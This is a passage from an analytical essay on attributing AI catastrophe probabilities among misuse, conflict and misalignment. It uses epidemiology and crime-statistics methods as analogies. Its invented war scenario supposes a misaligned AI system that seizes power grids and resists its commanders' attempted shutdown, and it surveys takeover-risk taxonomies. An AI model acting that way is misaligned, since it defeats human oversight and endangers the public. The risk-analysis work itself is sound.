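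A forecaster with only two categories would have to force this disaster into one of them or leave it out, in which case the two probabilities would add up to less than the total. Adding conflict as a third route solves that problem, though the generals' orders might also count as misuse under the broad definition used here.

### Asking for the main cause

A forecaster can also ignore the order of events and ask which cause mattered most. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and then to name the most likely primary cause from a list of four. The prompt told the models that the causes could interact and to choose the most important driver.

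| Cause offered to the models | Share of answers at default settings |
|---|---|
| Rogue AI: people cannot control AI systems far more intelligent than they are | 88% |
| AI race: competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | 10% |
| Organisational risks: accidents, leaks, thefts or a weak safety culture | 1% |
| Malicious use: people intentionally use AI to cause widespread harm | 0% |

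Each model named only the cause it rated most likely, so the 88% measures how often models ranked rogue AI first. It doesn't show that they attributed 88% of catastrophes to rogue AI and almost none to malicious use. A model that attributed 70% of catastrophes mainly to rogue AI would answer "rogue AI" every time, and so would a model that put the share at 40% and gave each of the other three causes 20%. Multiplying the 88% by the median risk estimate of 10% would therefore not give a probability for that route.

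The models did not always repeat their answers. Kauk asked each model the same question five times at every reasoning setting it offered, changing only the order of the four causes. All the runs named the same cause in 72% of the combinations of model and setting. If each answer had independently had an 88% chance of being "rogue AI", all five runs would have given that answer only about 53% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the 72% covers all settings and the 88% only the default ones, but it suggests that most models had a settled answer, while the choice was close for a minority.

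The descriptions of the causes overlap as well. The war story fits both the entry on the AI race, which mentions automated warfare in which accidents spiral out of control, and the entry on rogue AI, which mentions systems that become power-seeking. The entry on malicious use includes deliberately spreading uncontrolled AI agents, so it counts a mixture of misuse and loss of control as misuse. Bensinger would probably call the same case an accident if the person who released the agents had hoped to direct them.

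Kauk warns that the answers probably echo the models' training data, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or researchers. The answers are therefore weak evidence about which route is most dangerous, but they do show how completely a forced choice can remove a route from the results. Some of the models might well have named criminals as contributors to many catastrophes if the format had allowed it.

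The main-cause rule gives no figures for the 100 disasters, because the example doesn't specify which cause mattered most. In 35 of the 50 mixed disasters every cause was necessary, and in the other 15 either cause was enough, so these facts don't make any one cause of a disaster more important than the others. To pick a main cause, a forecaster would need another standard, such as which cause was the most unusual, the most blameworthy or the easiest to prevent. People who name a main cause without stating their standard may be using different ones.

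### Sorting by who built the system

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, avoids that vagueness with a fixed series of questions about the people who created the technology. A forecaster works down the list and stops at the first "no". The idea comes from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have covered every way a system could fail.

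| Question about the creators | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major effect on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
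| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the disaster is Type 6, weaponisation by a state. Any large-scale harm from AI falls into exactly one type. Critch and Russell admit that this alone doesn't make a classification useful, since asking whether the day of the month is a prime number would also put every disaster in exactly one group. They defend their questions by arguing that accountability is closely tied to where new risks might appear and which policies might work.

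Suppose the army in the war story built its own AI system. One group was accountable for the system, and the generals must have expected it to have a major effect. They also knew that the engineers had not finished testing it, so it is reasonable to say they anticipated a substantial risk. A system that directs missiles is meant to harm someone, and the army acts for a state, so the disaster is Type 6. Nobody intended the goal that led the system to resist shutdown, but that goal does not affect the classification, because the army's intention to harm enemy soldiers was enough for a "yes" at the fourth question.

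The disaster would be classified differently if somebody else had created the system, even if the war, the massacre and the seizure of the power grids were identical. It would be Type 4 if a software company had built the system to manage freight, foreseeing risks but intending no harm. It would be Type 1 if dozens of firms and laboratories had each contributed a part and none was primarily accountable.

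Critch and Russell's questions also lead to a different verdict on Bensinger's would-be dictator. Someone who builds an AI system to seize power by force intends harm, so the disaster is Type 5, or Type 6 if the person acts for a state, even if the system immediately escapes control. Bensinger counts the same disaster as an accident. The verdicts differ because Bensinger's scheme is meant to classify what the AI system does once it is running, while Critch and Russell's is meant to identify whose decisions led to the harm.

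The six types can't be converted neatly into the three routes. A state's AI weapon might belong under misuse or conflict, and Types 1 to 4 could each include some misalignment. The table of 100 disasters also doesn't specify who built the AI systems, so using this scheme to get figures for misuse, conflict and misalignment would require inventing many more details.

### Sorting by what would prevent the harm

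In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues divide AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, based on the kind of measure that would reduce each. Mistakes, for example, are a separate area because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce them, whereas misalignment calls for defences against a hostile AI system.

A scheme built for this purpose can put a disaster in more than one category. When a scenario belongs to several areas, Shah and colleagues recommend using the measures from each, and they say future work should look for measures designed for particular combinations of areas.

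The war story would call for measures against both misuse and misalignment. The officer's order alarmed the high command, so it presumably went against the intent of the army that developed the system. That makes it misuse even under DeepMind's narrower definition. The system's seizure of the grids was misalignment if it knew (in DeepMind's broad sense) that its developers would object.

However, the war doesn't count as a structural risk, although it was as necessary to the disaster as the order was. DeepMind's structural risks exclude any harm that a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented, and the officer could have prevented this one by refusing to give the order. This may not matter much to a company deciding how to build its products, since a company can't stop wars and DeepMind's plan leaves structural risks out of its scope. But a forecaster who used the four areas to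 estimate how much danger comes from conflict would get a figure that is too low.

### Police statistics and the most serious offence

Police forces in the United States long used a fixed order of priority, called the hierarchy rule, in their older crime reporting system. When an incident involved several crimes, they reported only the most serious one. The FBI (2023) gives the order as murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny and motor vehicle theft. If someone robbed and then murdered a victim, police reported only the murder. Arson and human trafficking were exceptions that police always counted.

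The rule probably survived from the days of paper forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)* (2025). It led to undercounts of less serious crimes. NIBRS drops the rule and lets police report up to ten offences for each incident.

Some people feared that dropping the rule would make crime seem to rise, because the police would start counting offences they used to leave out. The Congressional Research Service reviewed several studies and reports that none found a significant effect on crime rates, although the effect may be larger in small or low-crime areas. Presumably most recorded incidents involve only one offence on the list, so the order of priority rarely matters. The effect of a priority rule for AI catastrophes would likewise depend on how many of them have several causes. In the invented example, half do, so the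 order matters a great deal.

Police statisticians could also rank crimes by seriousness, since almost everyone agrees that murder is worse than theft. AI risk routes have no such ranking, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is equally serious whether it comes from a war or a misaligned system. A forecaster who puts misalignment first needs a reason other than seriousness, for example that it is the least familiar danger or the hardest to contain.

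### The 100 disasters under both rules

The last-step rule counts each disaster under the route that supplied the final event in the chain. In the war story, that event is the misaligned system's seizure of the power grids, because the later water and hospital failures don't belong to any route. The priority rule here puts misalignment first, then conflict, then misuse.

| Routes involved | Disasters | Last-step rule | Priority rule |
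|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | Misuse | Misuse |
| Conflict only | 10 | Conflict | Conflict |
| Misalignment only | 30 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Misuse and conflict | 10 | Misuse | Conflict |
| Misuse and misalignment | 15 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| Conflict and misalignment | 15 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| All three | 10 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| **Misuse / conflict / misalignment** | **100** | **20 / 10 / 70** | **10 / 20 / 70** |

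The last-step rule gives the routes probabilities of 2%, 1% and 7%, and the priority rule gives them 1%, 2% and 7%. Under both rules, the probability for misalignment is more than twice its first-cause figure.

The two rules differ only on the ten disasters in which a wartime commander releases a pathogen. They agree on misalignment because the example always puts it last in the chain, though in reality it could come earlier. Suppose that in the 15 disasters with both conflict and misalignment, a misaligned system provoked a war and human commanders then did the killing. The last-step figures would change to 20 / 25 / 55, and the priority figures would stay at 10 / 20 / 70. Forecasters using the priority rule need to know only which routes were involved, while those using the last-step rule also need to know their order.

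The price of that simplicity is that the order of priority largely determines the answer. With three routes there are six possible orders.

| Order of priority, highest first | Misuse / conflict / misalignment |
|---|---|
| Misalignment, conflict, misuse | 10 / 20 / 70 |
| Misalignment, misuse, conflict | 20 / 10 / 70 |
| Conflict, misalignment, misuse | 10 / 45 / 45 |
| Conflict, misuse, misalignment | 25 / 45 / 30 |
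| Misuse, misalignment, conflict | 45 / 10 / 45 |
| Misuse, conflict, misalignment | 45 / 25 / 30 |

A fixed order of priority assigns the top route every disaster in which it played any part, and the bottom route only those it caused alone. Depending on the order, the figures for misuse and conflict can each range from 1% to 4.5%, and the figure for misalignment from 3% to 7%. An organisation that works on one of these dangers could make it look much larger by moving it up the list. Publishing the order along with the figures would at least let readers notice this.

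### What a final defence has to stop

The best argument for the last-step rule is that it suits the people who have to stop the last step. Engineers who protect a country's power grid can't end a war or vet every officer who might give a criminal order, but they can make the grid harder for an AI system to seize. They need to know how often they would have to keep out a misaligned system. In the example, that is 70 disasters out of 100, and the first-cause figure of 30 would lead them to prepare for less than half of the danger.

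A defence at the last step also works against chains of events that nobody has foreseen. A power grid that can resist a hostile AI system will resist it whether a losing army, a criminal gang or a company in a hurry released it. The final event is often easier to establish because it happens close to the deaths, while the chain may have started with a training run years earlier.

But stopping the last step doesn't always prevent the catastrophe. In the 15 disasters where either cause was enough, a perfectly protected grid would not stop the epidemic. A late defence also has to work against a danger that is already fully developed, which is why the high command's attempted shutdown fails in the war story.

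The argument against both rules is that they obscure how the disasters began. Wars start 45 of the 100 disasters, but only ten are classed as conflict under the last-step rule and only 20 under the priority rule. A foreign ministry that saw a 1% figure for conflict might reasonably decide that AI catastrophes were a matter for engineers, even though a successful peace policy would have prevented many of the disasters classed as misalignment. Krueger similarly worried that calling such disasters accidents encouraged people to believe that developers only had to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

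A commenter on his post, zeshen, compared AI with guns. A gun is the immediate cause of death when an actor mistakes a real weapon for a prop, when a pupil attacks a school and when soldiers fight a war. The remedies are different: safety protocols on film sets, gun laws and school security, and better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is not much like a gun, and a misaligned system does differ in having goals of its own, which a defence at the last step can target. But the comparison still applies to the causes that come before the last step. Seventy disasters counted under misalignment include 30 that misalignment caused alone and 25 that began with a war, and a government would probably want different policies for the two groups.

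Reporting a single figure for each route also loses information. The Congressional Research Service notes that researchers using the old American crime statistics could not study incidents in which the same victim suffered several offences. Similarly, a reader who has only the figures 20 / 10 / 70 can't work out what another rule would have given, or how many of the disasters had more than one route.

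## Recording every cause that contributed

Death certificates hold much of the information that a single-cause table leaves out. Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, counted an average of 3.4 causes for each Australian death in 2017. Multiple-cause mortality statistics use the whole certificate. In the simplest version, statisticians count a death under every condition listed on it.

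A table that lists only one cause per death can leave out a lot, as high blood pressure shows. In Australia in 2015–17 it was the underlying cause of 2.2 deaths per 100,000 people a year, but it was listed on the death certificates of 76.4 per 100,000. It ranked fourth by number of mentions and was not among the 20 leading underlying causes. Doctors can treat high blood pressure, so a health ministry would want to know about those deaths.

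A table that lists only one cause per death can also show a trend that mostly reflects how deaths are recorded. *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data* (Dobson, McElwee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dementia, which rose from the fourth leading underlying cause of death in Australia in 2006 to the second by 2013. Deaths with dementia as the underlying cause rose by about 1% a year, deaths with dementia elsewhere on the certificate fell by about 1% a year, and the rate of deaths that mentioned it anywhere stayed stable. The paper uses this case to show that changes in certification and coding can affect the choice of underlying cause. Similarly, a forecaster who changed how they assign a main cause to AI catastrophes could raise the figure for one risk route without expecting any more catastrophes.

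### Overdose deaths by drug

The best-known official statistics that count every contributor are the American figures for drug overdoses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses two sets of ICD codes. The underlying-cause code shows that the person died of an overdose, and whether it was an accident, a suicide, a homicide or undetermined. Further codes, taken from the rest of the death certificate, show which types of drug contributed. If someone dies after taking fentanyl and cocaine, CDC counts the death under both drugs, and the notes to its *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts* describe the categories as "not mutually exclusive".

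The first-cause rule wouldn't help much here. Two drugs that a person takes together don't cause each other, so "due to" can't connect them, just as it can't connect the terrorists' epidemic with the unrelated system's power cuts.

The final figures for 2024 come from Garnett and Miniño (2026), in *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*.

| Type of drug | Overdose deaths involving it, 2024 |
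|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids other than methadone, such as fentanyl | 47,735 |
| Psychostimulants, such as methamphetamine | 28,722 |
| Cocaine | 21,945 |
| Natural and semisynthetic opioids, such as oxycodone | 7,989 |
| Methadone | 3,229 |
| Heroin | 2,743 |
| **Sum of the six rows** | **112,363** |
| **All overdose deaths** | **79,384** |

The six rows add up to 42% more than the number of people who died. Much of the overlap is between opioids and stimulants, but some is among the opioids. The four opioid rows add up to 61,696, although only 54,045 deaths involved any opioid.

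The 2025 figures are provisional. CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) puts total overdose deaths at 69,973. ACDIS, a trade association for hospital documentation specialists, gives estimates for four types of drug in *U.S. drug overdose deaths fall for third straight year in 2025*. They add up to 90,911, which is 30% above the total even though they leave out heroin and methadone.

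The columns also leave out some deaths. About 4% of the 2024 certificates named no specific drug, and some drugs, such as the sedative alprazolam, have no column in the table. A death that involved only alprazolam would be in the total but in none of the six rows. The rows exceed the total by 32,979, so there must be at least that many repeated entries, and probably more.

Counting a death under every drug that contributed makes the categories overlap, but it lets CDC track drugs that rarely kill alone. Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad (2026), in *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths*, searched the wording of death certificates for individual drugs. Xylazine, an animal sedative, first reached their top 15 in 2021, and by 2023 it had contributed to 6,096 deaths. Fentanyl contributed to 99% of the xylazine deaths. If coders had assigned each death to one main drug, they would probably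 have chosen fentanyl almost every time, and the table would have shown very little of xylazine's spread.

### AI taxonomies that allow overlap

Many researchers who classify AI risks have also given up on strictly separate categories. Some, like Shah and colleagues, simply let their categories overlap.

Other researchers ask several separate questions about each risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from published frameworks, records whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent and the entity responsible. Forecasters could likewise ask separately whether misuse, conflict and misalignment contributed to each disaster. In the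 war story all three did, and forecasters would not have to decide which mattered most.

Recording every cause works well for describing disasters, but a forecaster who wants probabilities still has to decide how to count a disaster with several causes. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, for example, the probabilities of the 18 risks that experts rated at 10% or more add up to at least 180%. Several catastrophes could happen in five years, which may explain some of the excess over 100%. The rest would come from experts who counted one catastrophe under several risks. The survey didn't measure overlap, so the size of each part is unknown.

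### Every contributor, or only the clear cases

If forecasters count each of the 100 disasters under every route that played a part, the result is 45 / 45 / 70.

| Routes involved | Disasters | Misuse | Conflict | Misalignment | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 10 | 10 | | | 10 |
| Conflict only | 10 | | 10 | | 10 |
| Misalignment only | 30 | | | 30 | 30 |
| Misuse and conflict | 10 | 10 | 10 | | 20 |
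| Misuse and misalignment | 15 | 15 | | 15 | 30 |
| Conflict and misalignment | 15 | | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| All three | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Total** | **100** | **45** | **45** | **70** | **160** |

The entries add up to 160 because the 40 disasters with two routes appear twice and the ten with three routes appear three times. In general, the sum is the number of disasters times the average number of routes per disaster, here 100 × 1.6. The probabilities for the three routes are 4.5%, 4.5% and 7%, which add up to 16%, although the chance of a catastrophe is 10%.

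Each of the three figures is correct on its own. The chance of a catastrophe in which misalignment plays a part is 7%, for example. Double counting becomes an error when somebody adds the figures, or subtracts the 7% from the total and concludes that only 3% is left for the other two routes.

Bishop and colleagues compare this kind of count with the usual one by dividing a condition's mentions by the number of deaths it started. The ratio is 1.0 for pancreatic cancer, which is almost always the underlying cause when it appears, 1.9 for ischaemic heart disease (narrowed arteries to the heart) and 2.2 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A ratio above 2 means that a condition contributes to more deaths started by something else than it starts itself. In the 100 disasters, the ratio is 1.0 for conflict, 1.8 for misuse and 2.3 for misalignment. Conflict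 starts every disaster it contributes to, while misalignment starts 30 and contributes to 40 that something else started. A forecaster who published both counts would show readers this difference.

A stricter method is to count only the disasters that have a single route, which gives 10 / 10 / 30. These figures are hard to dispute because no attribution rule could change where those disasters belong. But they leave out the other 50 disasters, so anyone who took their sum for the total would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% instead of 10%. The undercount grows with the share of mixed disasters. If Kasirzadeh is right that some catastrophes build up from many smaller harms, most of those would not appear under any route.

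Together, the two counts give the lowest and highest figures a route can receive under any rule that counts each disaster exactly once and assigns it, whole or in shares, only to routes that took part in it. The range is 30 to 70 for misalignment, and 10 to 45 each for misuse and conflict. The first-cause, last-step and priority figures all fall within these ranges. A forecaster who doesn't want to defend a particular rule could publish the ranges instead.

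### Dividing each death among its causes

Statisticians can use every cause on a death certificate without counting anyone twice by giving each cause a weight, so that the weights on one certificate add up to one. Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, tested three such methods on the 552,571 deaths that France recorded in 2010.

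In the formulas, *n* is the number of causes on the death certificate, *m* is the number of causes in Part 2 (the part for conditions outside the main chain), and *u* is a fixed weight between 0 and 1 for the underlying cause.

| Method | Underlying cause | Each other cause in Part 1 | Each cause in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual statistics | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 1/*n* |
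| Fixed weight, rest shared by all | *u* | (1 − *u*)/(*n* − 1) | (1 − *u*)/(*n* − 1) |
| Fixed weight, rest shared by Part 2 | *u* | 0 | (1 − *u*)/*m* |

If no other cause qualifies for a share, the underlying cause gets a weight of one. Statisticians calculate the total for a disease by adding up its weights over all death certificates. The weights on each certificate add up to one, so the totals for all diseases add up to the number of deaths.

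One of their examples is a patient who died of pneumonia due to chronic respiratory failure, due in turn to COPD, with diabetes and dementia in Part 2. With equal weights, each of the five conditions gets 0.2 of the death. With *u* set to 0.5 and the rest shared equally by the other four conditions, COPD gets 0.5 and the others get 0.125 each. If only the Part 2 conditions share the rest, COPD gets 0.5, diabetes and dementia get 0.25 each, and pneumonia and respiratory failure get nothing.

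Piffaretti and colleagues prefer the last of these methods. COPD led to the respiratory failure, which led to the pneumonia, so those two are not counted as separate processes, while diabetes and dementia are. Bishop and colleagues used the same method for 469,658 Australian deaths in 2015–17, also giving half the weight to the underlying cause. Both studies compared the resulting death rates with the usual ones.

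| Disease group | Change in France | Change in Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | +34% | +139% |
| Musculoskeletal diseases | +11% | +75% |
| Genitourinary diseases | +24% | +55% |
| Blood diseases | +26% | +50% |
| Endocrine diseases, including diabetes | +33% | +34% |
| Cancers | −7% | −12% |
| Infectious diseases | −14% | −15% |

The same groups rise and the same groups fall in both countries, but the size of some changes differs widely. Bishop and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including differences in the lists of causes, the treatment of vague entries, and how doctors fill in certificates.

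Rates for some single conditions changed much more than the rates for these groups. In Australia the weighted rate for high blood pressure was 482% higher than its usual rate, and the rate for kidney failure was 82% higher, while the rate for lung cancer was 17% lower and the rate for strokes and related diseases was 16% lower. Cancer rates fall under weighting because cancer is nearly always the underlying cause when it is recorded. It loses part of a death whenever the doctor lists another condition in Part 2, and it seldom gains a share of a death with a different underlying cause.

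With weighting, the deaths attributed to suicide fell by more than a third, from 9,132 to 5,850, and suicide dropped from ninth place to 19th. *Quantifying years of life lost in Australia* (Joshy, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) applied the same weights to the years of life lost to each cause. The years attributed to accidental drug poisoning fell by 39% for men and 38% for women, and those attributed to mental and behavioural disorders nearly tripled for both.

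Under the ICD convention for suicide, the whole death counts as suicide, whereas the weights assign part of it to the other causes on the certificate, presumably mental illness in many cases. A psychiatric service learns more from the weights about the deaths it might have helped to prevent, but someone who wants to know how many Australians killed themselves needs the figure of 9,132.

### Weights for the 100 disasters

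For AI disasters, the first cause takes the place of the underlying cause. With equal weights, each route gets half of a disaster that involved two routes and a third of one that involved three. The total for misuse is then 10 + 5 + 7.5 + 3.3 = 25.8, and the other totals are calculated the same way.

| Method | Misuse / conflict / misalignment | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Every contributor counted | 45 / 45 / 70 | 160 |
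| Only single-route disasters counted | 10 / 10 / 30 | 50 |
| Equal weights | 25.8 / 25.8 / 48.3 | 100 |
| Half to the first cause, rest shared by all | 25 / 27.5 / 47.5 | 100 |
| Half to the first cause, rest shared by causes outside its chain | 17.5 / 45 / 37.5 | 100 |

The last row uses the method that Piffaretti and colleagues prefer, and its results differ sharply from those in the two rows above. Conflict started the chain in 35 of the mixed disasters, so misuse and misalignment belong in Part 1 and receive no credit. A second route lies outside the chain, and receives half the credit, only in the 15 disasters with an epidemic and an unrelated misaligned system.

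The reasoning behind that method is weaker for AI. Pneumonia is a common complication of COPD, so treating the two as one process makes sense. A war may rush an untested system into command, but it doesn't usually give the system an unintended goal, and an army could fight the same war with a system that had no such goal. Piffaretti and colleagues concede that their method may be less suited to studying a complication than to studying the disease itself, and an alignment researcher's interest in the war story is like an interest in the complication.

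All three sets of weights give figures that are hard to interpret. Misalignment contributed to 70 disasters and started 30, but equal weights assign it 48.3, a number that doesn't correspond to any identifiable group of disasters. The weights also don't reflect whether each cause was necessary. Equal weights split a disaster in half both when removing either route would have prevented it and when removing one would have changed nothing.

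### Are the weights arbitrary?

The usual complaint about weighting is that a death certificate gives no basis for assigning the underlying cause 50% of a death rather than 40% or 70%. The people who devised the weights agree. Piffaretti and colleagues call the values subjective, and Bishop and colleagues describe every known weighting method as arbitrary. Both add that it is just as arbitrary to give the underlying cause 100%, as official statistics do. The same objection therefore applies to both approaches, but that doesn't help anyone choose a number.

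Their practical answer is sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other weights to see whether the conclusions hold. Dobson and colleagues did this for 1,663,234 Australians who died aged 60 or over, moving the weight on the underlying cause from 1 down to 0. Chronic lower respiratory disease accounted for 5.1% of deaths at every weight, but lung cancer's share fell from 5.5% at full weight to 3.0% at half, and the share for diseases caused by high blood pressure rose from 1.1% to 4.6%.

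Across the 100 disasters, if the first cause gets a share *u* of each mixed disaster and the other routes split the rest equally, conflict's total is 10 + 35*u* and misalignment's is 65 − 35*u*.

| Share for the first cause | Misuse / conflict / misalignment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25 / 45 / 30 |
| 90% | 25 / 41.5 / 33.5 |
| 70% | 25 / 34.5 / 40.5 |
| 50% | 25 / 27.5 / 47.5 |
| 30% | 25 / 20.5 / 54.5 |
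| 0% | 25 / 10 / 65 |

Misalignment is the largest route unless the first cause gets more than about 79% of the credit for each mixed disaster. People who disagree about the exact weight could still agree that misalignment is the largest, provided they all think later causes deserve at least a quarter of the credit. Misuse stays at 25 only because of the numbers in this example. As *u* falls, misuse loses as much from the 15 disasters it started as it gains from the 20 that conflict started.

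Varying *u* doesn't test every choice that affects the results. Bishop and colleagues got similar patterns from two other weighting schemes, but found their results highly sensitive to how finely they divided the list of causes and how they handled vague or duplicate entries. They therefore counted duplicate mentions only once.

Forecasters would have the same problem if they divided conflict into racing before a war and the war itself. If both happened in the 25 disasters that involve conflict and misalignment, equal weights for every entry would give conflict two thirds of any disaster it used to split evenly with misalignment. The totals would change from 25.8 / 25.8 / 48.3 to 25 / 30 / 45, though the disasters would be the same. A vague entry such as "loss of control" could gain share in much the same way. In the French data, equal weights raised the rate for symptoms and ill-defined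 causes by 253%, and Piffaretti and colleagues think such entries should probably get less weight.

Dobson and colleagues try to avoid an arbitrary weight by calculating the weights from the data. Suppose heart disease was the underlying cause of a death and diabetes contributed. They calculate the fraction of all deaths with heart disease as the underlying cause in which diabetes contributed, divide it by the number of contributing causes on this certificate, and assign the result to diabetes. The weight left after doing this for every contributing cause goes to the underlying cause. Shares of deaths mostly shift less than with a fixed weight of one half. Diseases caused by high blood pressure, for example, rise from 1.1% of deaths to 2.1%.

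In the 100 disasters, conflict comes first in 45, and misuse contributes to 20 of those. Misuse therefore gets 20/45 (44%) of any disaster that combines conflict and misuse without misalignment. Doing this for all the combinations gives a split of 22.7 / 27.2 / 50.1.

This method needs no judgement about *u*, but it makes the doubtful assumption that a cause bears more responsibility when it often accompanies the underlying cause. The officer's order in the war story wouldn't have contributed more to that disaster if officers in other imagined wars gave such orders more often. Forecasters would also be taking the frequencies from futures they had imagined, so their own guesses would decide the weights. Piffaretti and colleagues suggest that an international consensus could set the weights instead. Shapley shares, from game theory, are another option and depend on what each cause adds to the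 others.

### Reporting each combination separately

Forecasters could avoid both overlap and weights by giving every combination of routes its own row, so that each disaster appears once. Three routes give seven combinations, and the 100 disasters divide among them as 10, 10, 30, 10, 15, 15 and 10. From these rows, readers can work out the other counts in this section that depend only on which routes took part, including 45 / 45 / 70 and the equal-weight totals.

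CDC researchers have done something similar for drug overdoses. *Drug Overdose Deaths Involving Stimulants*, by Tanz, Miller and colleagues, covers 309,274 overdose deaths between January 2021 and June 2024. Stimulants and opioids together contributed to 43.1% of the deaths, stimulants without opioids contributed to 15.9%, and the other 41% did not involve stimulants.

Among people who died with stimulants and no opioids, 66.5% were at least 45 years old and 38.7% had a history of cardiovascular disease, compared with 44.2% and 21.2% of those who had taken both. The two groups also need different treatment, because the drugs that reverse an opioid overdose do nothing against the effects of a stimulant. Separate columns for cocaine, methamphetamine and fentanyl would have hidden these differences. A row for disasters that combine conflict and misalignment could be just as useful to a government,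 since it would show how often an arms-control agreement and better alignment might address the same danger.

Recording every cause leaves few cases in each group, because each extra route roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, from seven with three routes to 15 with four. The 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues have more than 16 million possible combinations, too many to ask experts about each one. At CDC, Garnett and colleagues leave out counts below ten to protect confidentiality, and don't show death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths because such rates are unreliable. Of the seven groups in the 100 disasters, only misalignment alone has at least 20 cases.

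The numbers in the example are stipulated, but a real forecaster would have to estimate them. Suppose the forecaster simulates 1,000 futures and the true chance of a disaster with all three routes is 1%. The simulation would produce 10 such disasters on average, but could easily produce as few as 4 or as many as 16. The count of all disasters involving misalignment would vary much less relative to its average of 70, usually falling between 54 and 86. Experts who rely on judgement have a similar problem, because few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 1.5% chance.

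Tanz and colleagues kept their groups large by using broad classes of drug. Forecasters could similarly report one figure for each single route and one for all mixtures, which gives 10, 10 and 30 for the single routes and 50 for the mixtures. These four figures add up to 100 and are fairly easy to estimate, but a foreign ministry couldn't tell from them that 35 of the 50 mixed disasters began with a war. Even the full list of seven combinations wouldn't show that, because it gives the routes involved but not their order.

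## Crediting a route with the disasters its removal would have prevented

The CDC counts an overdose death under every drug that contributed, whether or not the person would have survived without that drug. American courts sometimes have to decide whether the person would have survived. In April 2010 Joshua Banka died after a binge on marijuana, oxycodone and heroin, with two sedatives also in his system. Marcus Burrage had sold him the heroin, and federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if a death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant sold. Two medical experts testified that heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it.

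The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received 20 years. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), applying the but-for test, under which something causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The opinion gives the example of a baseball team whose first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would say so if it wins 5–2. A harm can still have many but-for causes, just as the 1–0 win also depended on the team's pitchers.

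For AI disasters, the test gives a but-for count, which is the number of disasters that would not have happened if a route had been absent. Forecasters who use it don't have to decide which cause came first or choose fixed weights for the causes. Unlike the court, they can also use likelihoods directly. One of the experts thought Banka's death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin, but that did not prove he would have lived. If the absence of misuse would cut the chance of a particular disaster from 100% to 20%, a forecaster can credit misuse with 0.8 of that disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes a similar variant in criminal law, in which courts ask whether an act was necessary for the chance of harm to be as high as it was.

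### Two death tolls for Hurricane Maria

The number of deaths a cause added can be very different from the number of death certificates that name it. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, the government put the death toll at 64. Almost a year later, a team at George Washington University estimated it at 2,975, as GW Today's *GW Researchers* (2018) reports. Governor Ricardo Rosselló made that the official toll, saying, "Although this is an estimate, it has a scientific basis," according to The National's *Hurricane Maria death toll raised to 2,975 in Puerto Rico*.

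The first figure depended on doctors and officials recognising the storm's part in each death. According to Science News' *Officials raise Puerto Rico’s death toll from Hurricane Maria to nearly 3,000*, the team found that doctors had no clear guidelines for certifying deaths in a disaster, so many certificates did not reflect the storm's role. For example, if a patient died of kidney failure after weeks without power for dialysis, a doctor could correctly have written only "kidney failure".

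The researchers instead used historical patterns, adjusted for age, sex and migration from the island, to estimate how many people would have died between September 2017 and February 2018 without the storm. The actual number of deaths was 22% higher.

An excess count like this doesn't identify which deaths the storm caused. The team planned to interview people to learn how the storm had contributed to particular deaths. The figure also depends on the estimate of normal deaths and on the period covered. A Harvard study had put the toll above 4,600, and the leader of the George Washington team attributed that higher figure to a failure to account accurately for household size. Deaths may also have stayed above normal after February, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018).

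### The population attributable fraction

Epidemiologists express such an excess as a share of all cases, which they call the population attributable fraction (PAF):

PAF = (*P* − *P*₀) / *P*

Here *P* is the probability of the outcome as things are, and *P*₀ is the probability if the factor had always been absent. In Puerto Rico there were 122 deaths for every 100 expected, so the fraction attributed to the storm is 22/122, or 18% of all deaths in those months.

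The whole island went through the hurricane, but most risk factors reach only part of a population. For those, epidemiologists often use Levin's formula:

PAF = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1))

In this version, *p* is the share of people exposed to the factor, and *RR*, the relative risk, is the probability of the outcome among exposed people divided by its probability among everyone else.

The same formula applies to the 1,000 imagined futures, of which 100 end in disaster. Suppose 200 of the futures include a serious conflict, and the 55 disasters in which conflict plays no part are spread evenly over all 1,000.

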